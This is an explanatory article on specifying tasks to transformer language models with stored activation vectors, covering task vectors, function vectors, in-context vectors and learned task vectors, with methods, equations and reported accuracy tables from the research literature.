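# Specifying Tasks for Neural Networks with Stored Activation Vectors Instead of Examples

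## What does it mean to specify a task with an activation vector?

A task vector is a stored list of numbers that makes a neural network perform a particular task, such as translating a word or naming a colour, when someone inserts it into the network's internal computation. It replaces the worked examples that a user would otherwise put in the input. The numbers are of the same kind as the network's activations, the values it computes while processing an input, and most task vectors are recorded activations. A researcher runs the model on some examples, copies its activations at one point, and inserts the copy at that point in a later run where the model receives only a new question. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) both described such vectors in October 2023, and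 several other groups reported similar findings under other names at about the same time.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It produces a sentence by appending one token to the text and repeating the calculation.

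The model first converts each token into a vector, which here means simply a list of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this starting vector to a basic definition without context: "bank" gets the same one whether the text is about rivers or loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers; GPT-J, a much smaller open model common in task vector experiments, has 28. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each token has its own, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state. For one token,

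hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + perceptron output of layer ℓ.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into the probabilities for the next one.

The attention output is a sum with one term for each of the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the current token's stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). This is how "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in a sentence can shift the vector for "bank" towards the meaning "riverbank". GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer and 448 in total. The multilayer perceptron, the other part of the layer,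 works on each token's vector separately.

This additive design makes it possible to insert a vector from outside. A later layer receives only the total, so it processes the inserted vector just as it would process the output of an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream until some layer removes it.

There is also good evidence that particular directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable things. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's response was that it was the bridge. It was less obvious that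 one vector could represent a task, because a task is a rule that connects many inputs to many outputs, not a single thing like a bridge.

### One task, given by examples and by a vector

Hendel and colleagues use this prompt as their illustration:

Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →

A capable language model continues the prompt with "Yellow". Nobody has trained it for this exercise, and its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Performing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and "Corn" is the query. Without the demonstrations, only the zero-shot prompt "Corn →" is left, and nothing in it indicates whether the answer should be the colour, the plural, the French word or the price.

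The vector method reaches the same answer in two runs. In the first run, the model receives the demonstrations followed by a dummy query: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". We copy the hidden state at the last arrow after a chosen layer L, and this copy is the task vector. In the second run, the model receives only "Corn →". After the first L layers have run as usual, we overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish. The model again outputs "Yellow", although this prompt contains no demonstrations. Replacing an activation in one run with one recorded in another is called patching.

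Overwriting destroys whatever the model had computed at the arrow, but the token "Corn" has its own residual stream, which is unchanged, and heads in the layers above L can still copy from it. The vector therefore supplies the rule and the query supplies the input. The vector is recorded with "Plum" as the query because heads at the last arrow could already have copied from the query by layer L. A vector recorded with "Corn" might simply contain the answer for corn, so a successful second run would prove very little.

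Hendel and colleagues put the idea into an equation. Let S be the demonstrations, x the query and T the transformer. Then

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)).

The left side is ordinary in-context learning, with everything in one prompt. On the right, A compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ = A(S), and f applies that vector to the query without further access to S. The two sides need not match, because in an ordinary run every layer at the final arrow could still use the demonstrations directly. They match only approximately, with patched runs keeping about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of in-context learning over 18 simple tasks.

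*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task vector as successfully formed when the model's performance with it exceeds zero-shot performance and comes close to in-context performance. Both conditions are needed. Zero-shot performance is often very low, so a vector can improve on it greatly and still lose much of what the demonstrations conveyed.

### Obtain, store, inject

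*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) divides the method into extraction and inference. It is useful to add storage as a separate stage between them, since a vector may stay in a file for months before anyone uses it.

The simplest way to obtain a vector is to make the single recording described above. Todd and colleagues first ran many prompts for the same task and averaged the hidden states at the last token. They then found a method that worked better, which is to select a small set of attention heads (ten of GPT-J's 448), average each head's output over the task's prompts, and sum these averages. They named the result a function vector. Another kind, the learned task vector, requires no recordings. It is produced by gradient descent, the same procedure of small repeated corrections that trains networks.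 Here, gradient descent adjusts the vector's entries until the model gives the right answers on labelled data.

An activation vector has to be stored with a record of the model and its version, the layer, the token position and the method of insertion. The vector's effect depends on the weights of one particular network, and the vector was made for a certain layer and position, so someone who has only the numbers cannot repeat the result.

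Injection comes in two forms. Replacement is the patching of the corn example. Addition leaves the existing hidden state h in place and adds the vector v to it, usually multiplied by a number λ, the scale:

h′ = h + λv.

Todd et al. and Kwon et al. both add their function vectors to the residual stream. Addition keeps what the model has already computed at that position, but it also requires choosing a scale for the vector. If the scale is too small, the vector has no effect, and if it is too large, the vector can overwhelm everything else in the stream.

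### Other vectors with similar names

The term "task vector" is older than the method just described. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced it for a difference between weights. They take a trained model, fine-tune it (that is, train it further on data for one task), and subtract the old weights from the new ones, entry by entry:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original).

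Adding τ to the original weights gives back the fine-tuned model, but task vectors can also be subtracted or added together. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. In image classification, adding the vectors of two tasks to one model preserved on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialised models.

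Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name "task vector" and noted in a footnote that their vectors are in activation space. The two kinds of vector have little in common beyond their purpose. A weight-space vector has one entry for every weight it alters, which can mean billions, while an activation-space vector for a single layer has as many entries as the residual stream, from hundreds to tens of thousands. Making a weight-space vector requires fine-tuning. Once added, it changes the model for every input until someone subtracts it, but it adds no computation when the model runs. An activation-space vector leaves the weights unchanged and acts only in the runs where someone injects it, so the same model can name colours for one query and translate the next. In the literature on in-context learning, "task vector" without a qualifier means the activation-space kind.

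Steering vectors are more similar to vectors that specify tasks. A steering vector is any vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and most change tone, attitude or topic. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", then uses the difference to shift the sentiment of generated text from negative to positive. With many positive and negative examples, subtracting the mean activation on the negative ones from the mean on the positive ones gives a contrastive vector.

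In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues built vectors for six emotions in this way from about 54,000 Reddit comments. They define style as how something is said rather than what is said. When 190 people rated the steered texts, they perceived more of the intended emotion at a scale of about 0.15 and could still follow the text. The effect was large for disgust and fear and close to zero for surprise. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies a similar contrast to character traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery).

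A task vector that someone adds to the stream is also a steering vector, but researchers can test it differently from a style vector. It has to determine which reply to a prompt such as "Corn →" is correct, so they can score the model's replies against right answers. A vector for joy could make the reply more cheerful without determining which reply is correct, so researchers have to rate how strongly the style shows. The distinction is not sharp, because one of Anthropic's persona vectors is for hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, and it changes what a model says as well as how it says it.

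### Who can use such a vector, and why they would

All these techniques require access to the model's internals. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that most people use language models through an interface that accepts only text. These users can write demonstrations but cannot inject activation vectors. The developer of a closed model can inject them, and so can anyone who runs a model with published weights, which is why the early experiments used open models such as GPT-J and LLaMA.

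Even for someone with the access needed to inject a vector, it will not necessarily do better than a prompt. Injection lets the user choose the direction, strength, layer and token position, which a prompt does not. But Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, observe that this flexibility does not reliably improve results, and that prompting remains competitive with common steering methods and sometimes beats them when text quality is taken into account. They are discussing steering in general, and comparisons on tasks with right answers may give different results.

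People usually specify tasks with activation vectors to avoid long prompts. Demonstrations tend to improve accuracy, and more of them tend to improve it further, but the model has to process them again with every query unless the operator sets aside memory for the activations they produce. Kwon and colleagues start from this problem. A stored vector allows the work to be done once, in advance.

Averaging also lets a vector draw on more examples than the maximum prompt length allows. For example, one could run a hundred separate prompts of ten demonstrations each and average the recorded activations, so that the vector draws on a thousand examples. Experiments would have to show whether the extra examples improve the vector, since averaging can make the task information less clear as well as clearer.

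A vector can also be useful outside the setting it came from. Todd and colleagues extracted an antonym vector from lists of word pairs, and it made GPT-J produce antonyms in the middle of ordinary sentences in roughly half the cases or more. Kwon and colleagues applied vectors from a larger model to smaller ones, which may lack the capacity or prompt length to learn as much from demonstrations, and report a 6.4% gain in classification accuracy.

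Many researchers care less about savings than about what they can learn from the vectors about how a model represents a task. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in programming, a short piece of data that identifies which procedure a program should run but doesn't contain the procedure. In their account, the vector only triggers the task, and the rest of the network carries it out. If that is right, a function vector can call on an ability the model learned in training, but should be of little use if the model lacks that ability.

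## How is a task vector extracted from examples?

In October and November 2023, three groups published ways to extract a task vector without gradient descent, and much later work builds on them. Hendel and colleagues copied a single hidden state. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads, which they chose by measuring how much each head affected the answer. Liu, Ye and colleagues, in *In-context Vectors*, used the difference between the model's activations on an example's input and on its output.

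### Copying one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues started from learning theory, where a learning algorithm uses training examples to pick one function from a fixed family. For linear classifiers, every function in the family computes θ · x, and training finds θ. A transformer could instead learn in context by comparing the query with each demonstration and copying the answer of the most similar one, in which case there would be no θ to find. The equation T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)) describes the first possibility, with θ = A(S). It requires that θ not depend on the query and that f not use the demonstrations except through θ.

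An ordinary run meets neither condition, because the heads at the final arrow can read the whole prompt. Using a dummy query ("Plum" in the corn example) meets the first condition. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking the heads from reading it, but accuracy was poor. Leaving the demonstrations out of the second run meets the second condition.

The equation does not determine L, the layer where A ends and f begins, so Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and kept the one that gave the patched model the highest accuracy on a development set (examples set aside for such choices). Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, which was similar in three LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers. This makes sense if early layers have not yet extracted the rule from the demonstrations and too few layers remain after a late one to apply it.

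They tested seven open models on 18 tasks of four kinds: simple operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar, and factual knowledge. Every answer was a single token. Against the 80 to 90% of in-context accuracy that patched runs kept, the same models reached only 10 to 20% when they received the query with neither demonstrations nor a vector. These averages cover large differences between tasks, as some of the results for LLaMA 13B show:

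| Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter (b → a) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

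The vector for the previous-letter task works poorly, but the model also fails half the time when it has the demonstrations, so extraction is only part of the problem. The model can usually pick the first item of a list without demonstrations or a vector, so a high score with the vector is much weaker evidence that extraction worked for that task than for the past tense.

If the vector represents the rule, it should not depend much on which examples it came from. To check this, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

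Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the demonstrations conflict. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another at the final arrow. With demonstrations of the next letter and a vector for uppercase, accuracy on the uppercase task was 0.77. With demonstrations that picked the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, accuracy on the first item was 0.78. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, accuracy on the "-ing" form was 0.95. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. The evidence is good but supports a slightly narrower claim, because patching erases whatever information about the demonstrated task the arrow's residual stream held. The test shows that the later layers seldom rebuild this information from the demonstrations,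 and it covers only three pairs of tasks.

One can also try to read a task vector as words. A model's last step normally converts the final hidden state into token probabilities, but it can also be applied to a vector from a middle layer. For the French to English task in LLaMA 13B, the 20 most probable tokens included "English" and "translate", and for the task of giving the previous letter, they included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words had appeared in the prompts. But the same lists also contained "Mason" and "Stuart", and other models gave less informative results. GPT-J's vector for capitals decoded mostly to names of cities, which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task, and Pythia 12B's decoded almost entirely to single letters. Decoded words are therefore an unreliable way to find out what an unlabelled vector does.

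### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

Todd and colleagues averaged the hidden state from many antonym prompts and added it to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12. The model then gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words without demonstrations. Much of that hidden state may have nothing to do with the task, so they looked for the components that bring the task information to the last token. They examined only attention heads, since no other component moves information between tokens.

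Their method was causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much an intermediate component contributes to an outcome by changing that component and leaving the input as it is. They began with 100 prompts for each task t, each with ten demonstrations and a query. They recorded what every head added to the residual stream at the last token and averaged it over the prompts:

ā(h, t) = mean of a(h, p) over the prompts p for task t,

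where a(h, p) is the output of head h on prompt p.

They then needed prompts on which the model would do badly, so that they could see which heads repaired the damage. For these they kept the same format but paired the inputs with randomly chosen outputs, for example "hot → tiny, big → cold". Such a shuffled prompt still shows what kind of words to expect, but no longer any rule that connects them. The model usually assigns a lower probability to the correct answer y. Todd and colleagues ran the shuffled prompt p̃ again with the output of a single head replaced by its average from the good prompts. The change in probability is that head's causal indirect effect:

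CIE(h, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with head h set to ā(h, t)) − P(y | p̃).

A positive value means that the head's usual output for the task makes the correct answer more probable, even though the demonstrations are useless. The average indirect effect is the mean of these values, first over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over tasks:

AIE(h) = mean over tasks t of [mean over shuffled prompts p̃ for t of CIE(h, p̃)].

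For GPT-J they used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. With 448 heads, this comes to 201,600 patched runs. They ranked the heads by AIE and kept the top ten as a set H. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' averages:

v(t) = sum of ā(h, t) over the heads h in H.

Todd and colleagues use the same ten heads for every task. The vectors for antonyms and French differ only because these heads produce different outputs on the two kinds of prompt. They chose ten because adding more heads helped little on most tasks in GPT-J. They used 20 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B.

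The ten heads are in different layers, but the method adds their sum at a single layer. This works only if neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways. Todd and colleagues tested this assumption by adding each head's average at the head's own layer instead. Accuracy was about the same for most tasks, but lower for French and higher for the past tense.

### An example with invented numbers

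Suppose the task is to give a word's antonym, and there are only two shuffled prompts, one ending in "hot" and the other in "early". The table shows invented probabilities for the correct answer, with the causal indirect effect in brackets.

| Run | "hot", answer "cold" | "early", answer "late" | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Head 1 replaced | 0.22 (+0.12) | 0.26 (+0.06) | +0.09 |
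| Head 2 replaced | 0.11 (+0.01) | 0.17 (−0.03) | −0.01 |

If head 1 had a mean effect of 0.03 on one other task, its AIE over the two tasks would be (0.09 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.06. We would keep head 1 and drop head 2. Suppose a third head also scores well, and the residual stream has three entries instead of GPT-J's 4,096. If the average outputs on good antonym prompts are (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) for head 1 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) for head 3, the function vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.2, 0.2).

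The real effects are similar in size. The strongest head in GPT-J had an AIE of about 0.053, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B about 0.037, so the best head on its own raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points. Testing heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter only in combination. Researchers have since proposed other ways to choose heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from what would be expected from ordinary text, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates heads that support the answer from heads that suppress it.

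### How well function vectors worked

Todd and colleagues' main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, past tense and plurals. They added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. In GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy was 5.5% with no vector added, 9.5% with the average hidden state and 57.5% with the function vector. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

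The vectors worked even better on shuffled prompts, raising GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. A shuffled prompt already shows the format and the type of answer, so the vector probably needs to supply less information than in a zero-shot prompt.

Function vectors work better than averaged hidden states, which scored 9.5%, when both are added under Todd and colleagues' conditions. This doesn't refute Hendel and colleagues, who got good results in GPT-J from a hidden state, because the methods differed. Hendel's group replaced the hidden state at a layer they had searched for, while Todd's group added an average to the existing one. The two groups also used different prompt formats and tasks.

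Todd and colleagues measured all these accuracies only on queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% is the share of the model's in-context successes that the vector reproduces. If a model solved 80 of 100 queries with demonstrations, a vector that reproduced 57.5% of those would answer 46 of the original 100 correctly, plus any that only the vector got right. But when they repeated the GPT-J test on all queries, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the rest.

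On 34 further tasks, average zero-shot accuracy with function vectors was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on a few tasks, including giving synonyms, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and matching athletes to their sports.

To test whether a vector depends on the layout of its source prompts, Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" and injected them into prompts with 20 other layouts, such as "Input: … Output: …" or "x: … f(x): …". Average zero-shot accuracy was 40.0%, against 6.2% without the vector, but it varied widely between layouts, with a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points. Results were also uneven in ordinary sentences. The past-tense vector produced the right form 67.2% of the time after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually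 means', but only 16.1% after "When I think of x, I usually". Later work has found a stronger dependence on format, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the heads with large causal effects are mostly different from those whose activity stays the same across formats.

Making a certain class of words more probable explains part of a function vector's effect for some tasks and almost none of it for others. The vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so it might promote cities in general while the query selects the right one. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing new vectors that decoded to the same 100 top words with almost the same probabilities. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms.

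Antonyms also rule out the explanation that the function vector is a fixed offset from one word to another. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", then adding v to the vector for "small" would have to give the vector for "big" again. That requires 2v = 0, so v would be zero and adding it would change nothing. The model must therefore do some further computation with the function vector after it is added.

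### Adding vectors to combine tasks

If function vectors behave like ordinary vectors, it should be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted three vectors: one for copying the first item, one for copying the last item, and one for giving the capital of the first. They combined these to get a vector for the capital of the last item, here Paris:

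v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

If each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation, subtracting v(first, copy) removes "first" and "copy" and leaves "last" and "capital". The next table compares the result with ten demonstrations of the combined task and with a function vector extracted from such demonstrations. Unlike the earlier accuracies, the table's accuracies include queries that the model could not solve with demonstrations.

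| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: combined vector | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
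| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

For capitals in GPT-J, the combined vector did almost twice as well as the demonstrations. In Llama 2 13B, however, it was right only 37% of the time on the same task, against 73% for the extracted vector. In the 70B model, the combined and extracted vectors performed nearly equally well on every task, which is good evidence that addition works there. When both did badly, as for French, addition was probably not the cause, since a vector made directly from the right demonstrations did no better.

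Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because the model selects an item and transforms it in separate operations. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) later summed trained vectors for pairs of tasks, such as antonyms and French translation. The sums were competitive on the combined tasks, though vectors trained on those combined tasks did better.

### The direction from inputs to outputs

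Liu, Ye and colleagues' in-context vector does not come from a prompt full of demonstrations. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, describe the method and test it against function vectors. It uses a small number of pairs, typically five, each with an input x and a desired output y. To make a model less toxic, x could be an insulting sentence and y a polite version of it. The difference between the model's activations on the two is

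d = h(y) − h(x),

and the in-context vector is the principal direction of these differences over all the pairs. It goes into the residual stream at every layer and every token position, with an adjustable strength, whereas a function vector goes in at one layer and the last token.

The principal direction is usually the direction along which the differences vary most, which can be very different from the direction of their mean. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean is (3, 0), but the differences vary only in the second entry, so the direction of greatest variance is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean. Without the usual step of subtracting the mean first, the result is (1, 0) instead. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) discusses the extreme case where all the differences are equal. The mean then recovers the shared difference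 exactly, but there is no direction of greatest variance. The sign of the principal direction is also arbitrary, because v and −v fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign that points towards the positive examples.

This method should suit tasks in which every output differs from its input in the same way, such as turning insulting sentences into polite ones. It is a bad fit for antonyms, because the difference for "hot → cold" is the exact opposite of the difference for "cold → hot", and no single direction can represent both.

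Brumley and colleagues found roughly this division in Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on all four tasks with a definite answer: antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capitals of countries. Liu's group had reported that in-context vectors could control capital letters, but Brumley and colleagues measured 25.9% accuracy on capitalisation with the original format for the pairs, slightly below the 28.8% that the model reached without any vector. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when they changed the pairs so that both halves contained the same question, one with the correct answer and the other with a few random words, but this was still below the function vector's 97.1%.

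In-context vectors did better than function vectors on the two tasks that concern how a text is written. With the changed format, the in-context vector raised the share of replies that a classifier did not mark as unsafe from 67.2% to 96.2%, while the function vector lowered it to 40.5%. When the task was to continue negative reviews in a positive tone, the in-context vector raised the success rate from 23.8% to 86.5%, and the function vector lowered it to 15.4%.

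The replies that earned these high scores were less fluent. On the first of these tasks, a measure of the variety of words in the replies fell from 83.2 to 47.4, and one steered reply to an insulting question consisted mostly of the phrase "However, the law" repeated. The original format for the pairs gave more fluent text and a somewhat weaker effect. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive replies from the scoring. They also reported the best in-context vector from a range of strengths and numbers of pairs but did not tune the function vectors, which favours the in-context vectors. But they left out the instruction to paraphrase that Liu's group had added to each prompt, which made the task harder.

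They explain the function vectors' failures in terms of the heads' indirect effects. When they added up the effects of the 20 strongest heads for each task, the total was large for naming countries' capitals and small for making text less toxic, and it correlated strongly with how well the function vector worked. If no small group of heads has much influence on a task, summing their outputs won't produce a useful vector. One can check for this before injecting anything.

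### The 2023 methods on newer models

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the early experiments mostly used tasks that are easy to infer from a few examples and have one-token answers. The methods also do not always work on newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports function vectors that worked in Alibaba's Qwen3 models but none that could make Google's Gemma 3 perform a task without examples.

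Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, compared all three methods on 12 classification benchmarks, which include sorting news stories by topic and judging the sentiment of reviews. Average accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | No examples | Hendel's task vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
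| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 61.0 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

No method is best on all three models, and each method fails at least once to improve on the unaided model. The function vector recovers about half of the gain from demonstrations in Gemma 2 and none of it in Llama 3.2, and it makes Qwen3.5 perform worse. Woo and colleagues ran these comparisons to support their own method, but they followed the settings in the original papers and averaged five runs.

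The difference from the 2023 results has a lot to do with the prompts. A prompt like "Corn →" doesn't indicate the task, so even a rough vector can improve accuracy enormously. In these benchmarks, the models are right most of the time without examples, and demonstrations add only five to eight percentage points. For Gemma 2, the function vector helped most on benchmarks where demonstrations also helped a great deal. It raised accuracy on news topics from 78.2% to 88.0%, while demonstrations raised it to 88.6%. On a benchmark of true and false statements about well-known things, the vector lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%, although demonstrations raised it to 92.7%.

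## Can a better vector be trained or selected?

How well a recorded vector works depends on the layer, the choice of attention heads, and the rule the model inferred from the examples during recording. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) injected recorded vectors into each layer of Llama 3.1 8B in turn and found them far less accurate in late layers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that selecting heads for their causal effect gives different heads than selecting them for consistency across prompt formats. A wrongly inferred rule is the hardest problem to fix by better recording, because even a perfect copy of the model's activations will contain the wrong rule.

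### Training the vector directly

To make a learned task vector, Yang and colleagues add a vector θ to the hidden state of a query x that has no demonstrations, and adjust θ by gradient descent to minimise

loss(θ) = −log P(y | x, θ),

where y is the correct answer. If the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.05 after "hot", the loss is 3.0, and if the vector raises the probability to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.22. Each correction moves the entries of θ in the direction that lowers the loss, while the model's weights stay frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, training one vector means adjusting 4,096 numbers and leaving eight billion alone.

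For antonyms, Yang and colleagues used 240 labelled words for training and another 160 to decide when to stop. They trained for at most ten passes of 100 examples each, stopped early if accuracy on the second set failed to improve twice in a row, and kept the best vector.

The learned task vector was tested on seven tasks: antonyms, capitals of countries, giving a word's first letter in uppercase, and four classification benchmarks. Whichever single layer it was injected at, it was more accurate than both kinds of recorded vector. In early layers it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations, which was slightly below 80%. Accuracy declined with depth, but a vector trained for a late layer still worked there to some extent. Late layers can therefore use an injected vector, so the recorded ones must fail there for some other reason.

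The next table shows average accuracy, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer and position they used.

| Place of injection | Hendel's task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, last token | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Layer 16, fourth token | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Layer 16, last five tokens | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
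| Every fourth layer, last token | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Every fourth layer, last five tokens | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Layer 16, last token, prompt with demonstrations | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

Position matters much less for a learned vector than for a recorded one. Adding vectors helps only a little, and adding too many hurts. Placing five at the last five tokens gained three points, but spreading 40 or more over positions and layers lost 32. Yang and colleagues traced this loss to the three simple word tasks and suspect that the vectors overfit to peculiarities of the training examples.

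The recorded vectors had some disadvantages in this comparison. Yang and colleagues added them halfway through the model and used 100 heads, whereas Todd and colleagues usually add function vectors about a third of the way through and used 20 heads in a Llama model of similar size. But these details can't explain so wide a gap, and the learned vector also did better at the other layers. More importantly, the prompts contained eight labelled examples, while several hundred were available to train the learned vector. Its advantage over demonstrations therefore shows that one vector can hold more task information than eight examples convey, but not that training makes better use of the same eight examples.

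Learned vectors also depend heavily on the answer words. Yang and colleagues trained one on SNLI, a benchmark where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and answers "true", "maybe" or "false". When they injected it on the other tasks, the model scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar benchmark with the answers "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on each of the others. Random guessing would get about half of RTE right, so the vector probably carried information about which words to use and little about how to choose between them.

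The method can also produce answers longer than one word. Yang and colleagues trained a vector for choosing a small immediate reward over a larger later one, using 500 questions that offer this choice. A language model rated replies produced with the vector as closer to the intended choice than replies to prompts with demonstrations.

Training a vector is a very small form of fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with two established methods on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Prefix tuning trains extra vectors that the attention heads process as if they came from earlier tokens. The learned task vector reached 92.89%, LoRA 91.63% and prefix tuning 85.67%. These results come from only one dataset. To keep the number of trained values similar, Yang and colleagues also restricted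 both established methods to the first layer and LoRA to the smallest possible correction. LoRA normally changes many layers, which gives it far more capacity.

### Matching the model's answers under demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues instead want the model to answer as it would with the demonstrations, whether that answer is right or wrong. They call their method the linear task vector. Both groups shorten their method's name to LTV, although the two methods have little in common.

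To measure how close a vector comes to this target, they compare two probability distributions over the possible answers, one with demonstrations and one with the vector:

d = average over queries of Σ P_dem(c) · log [P_dem(c) / P_vec(c)],

where the sum runs over the answers c. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with demonstrations and 0.6 with the vector, and "negative" gets the rest, d is about 0.23 for that query. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to calculate it. Kwon and colleagues computed d for four older methods on four benchmarks and two models, each with 20 sets of demonstrations. A lower d went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

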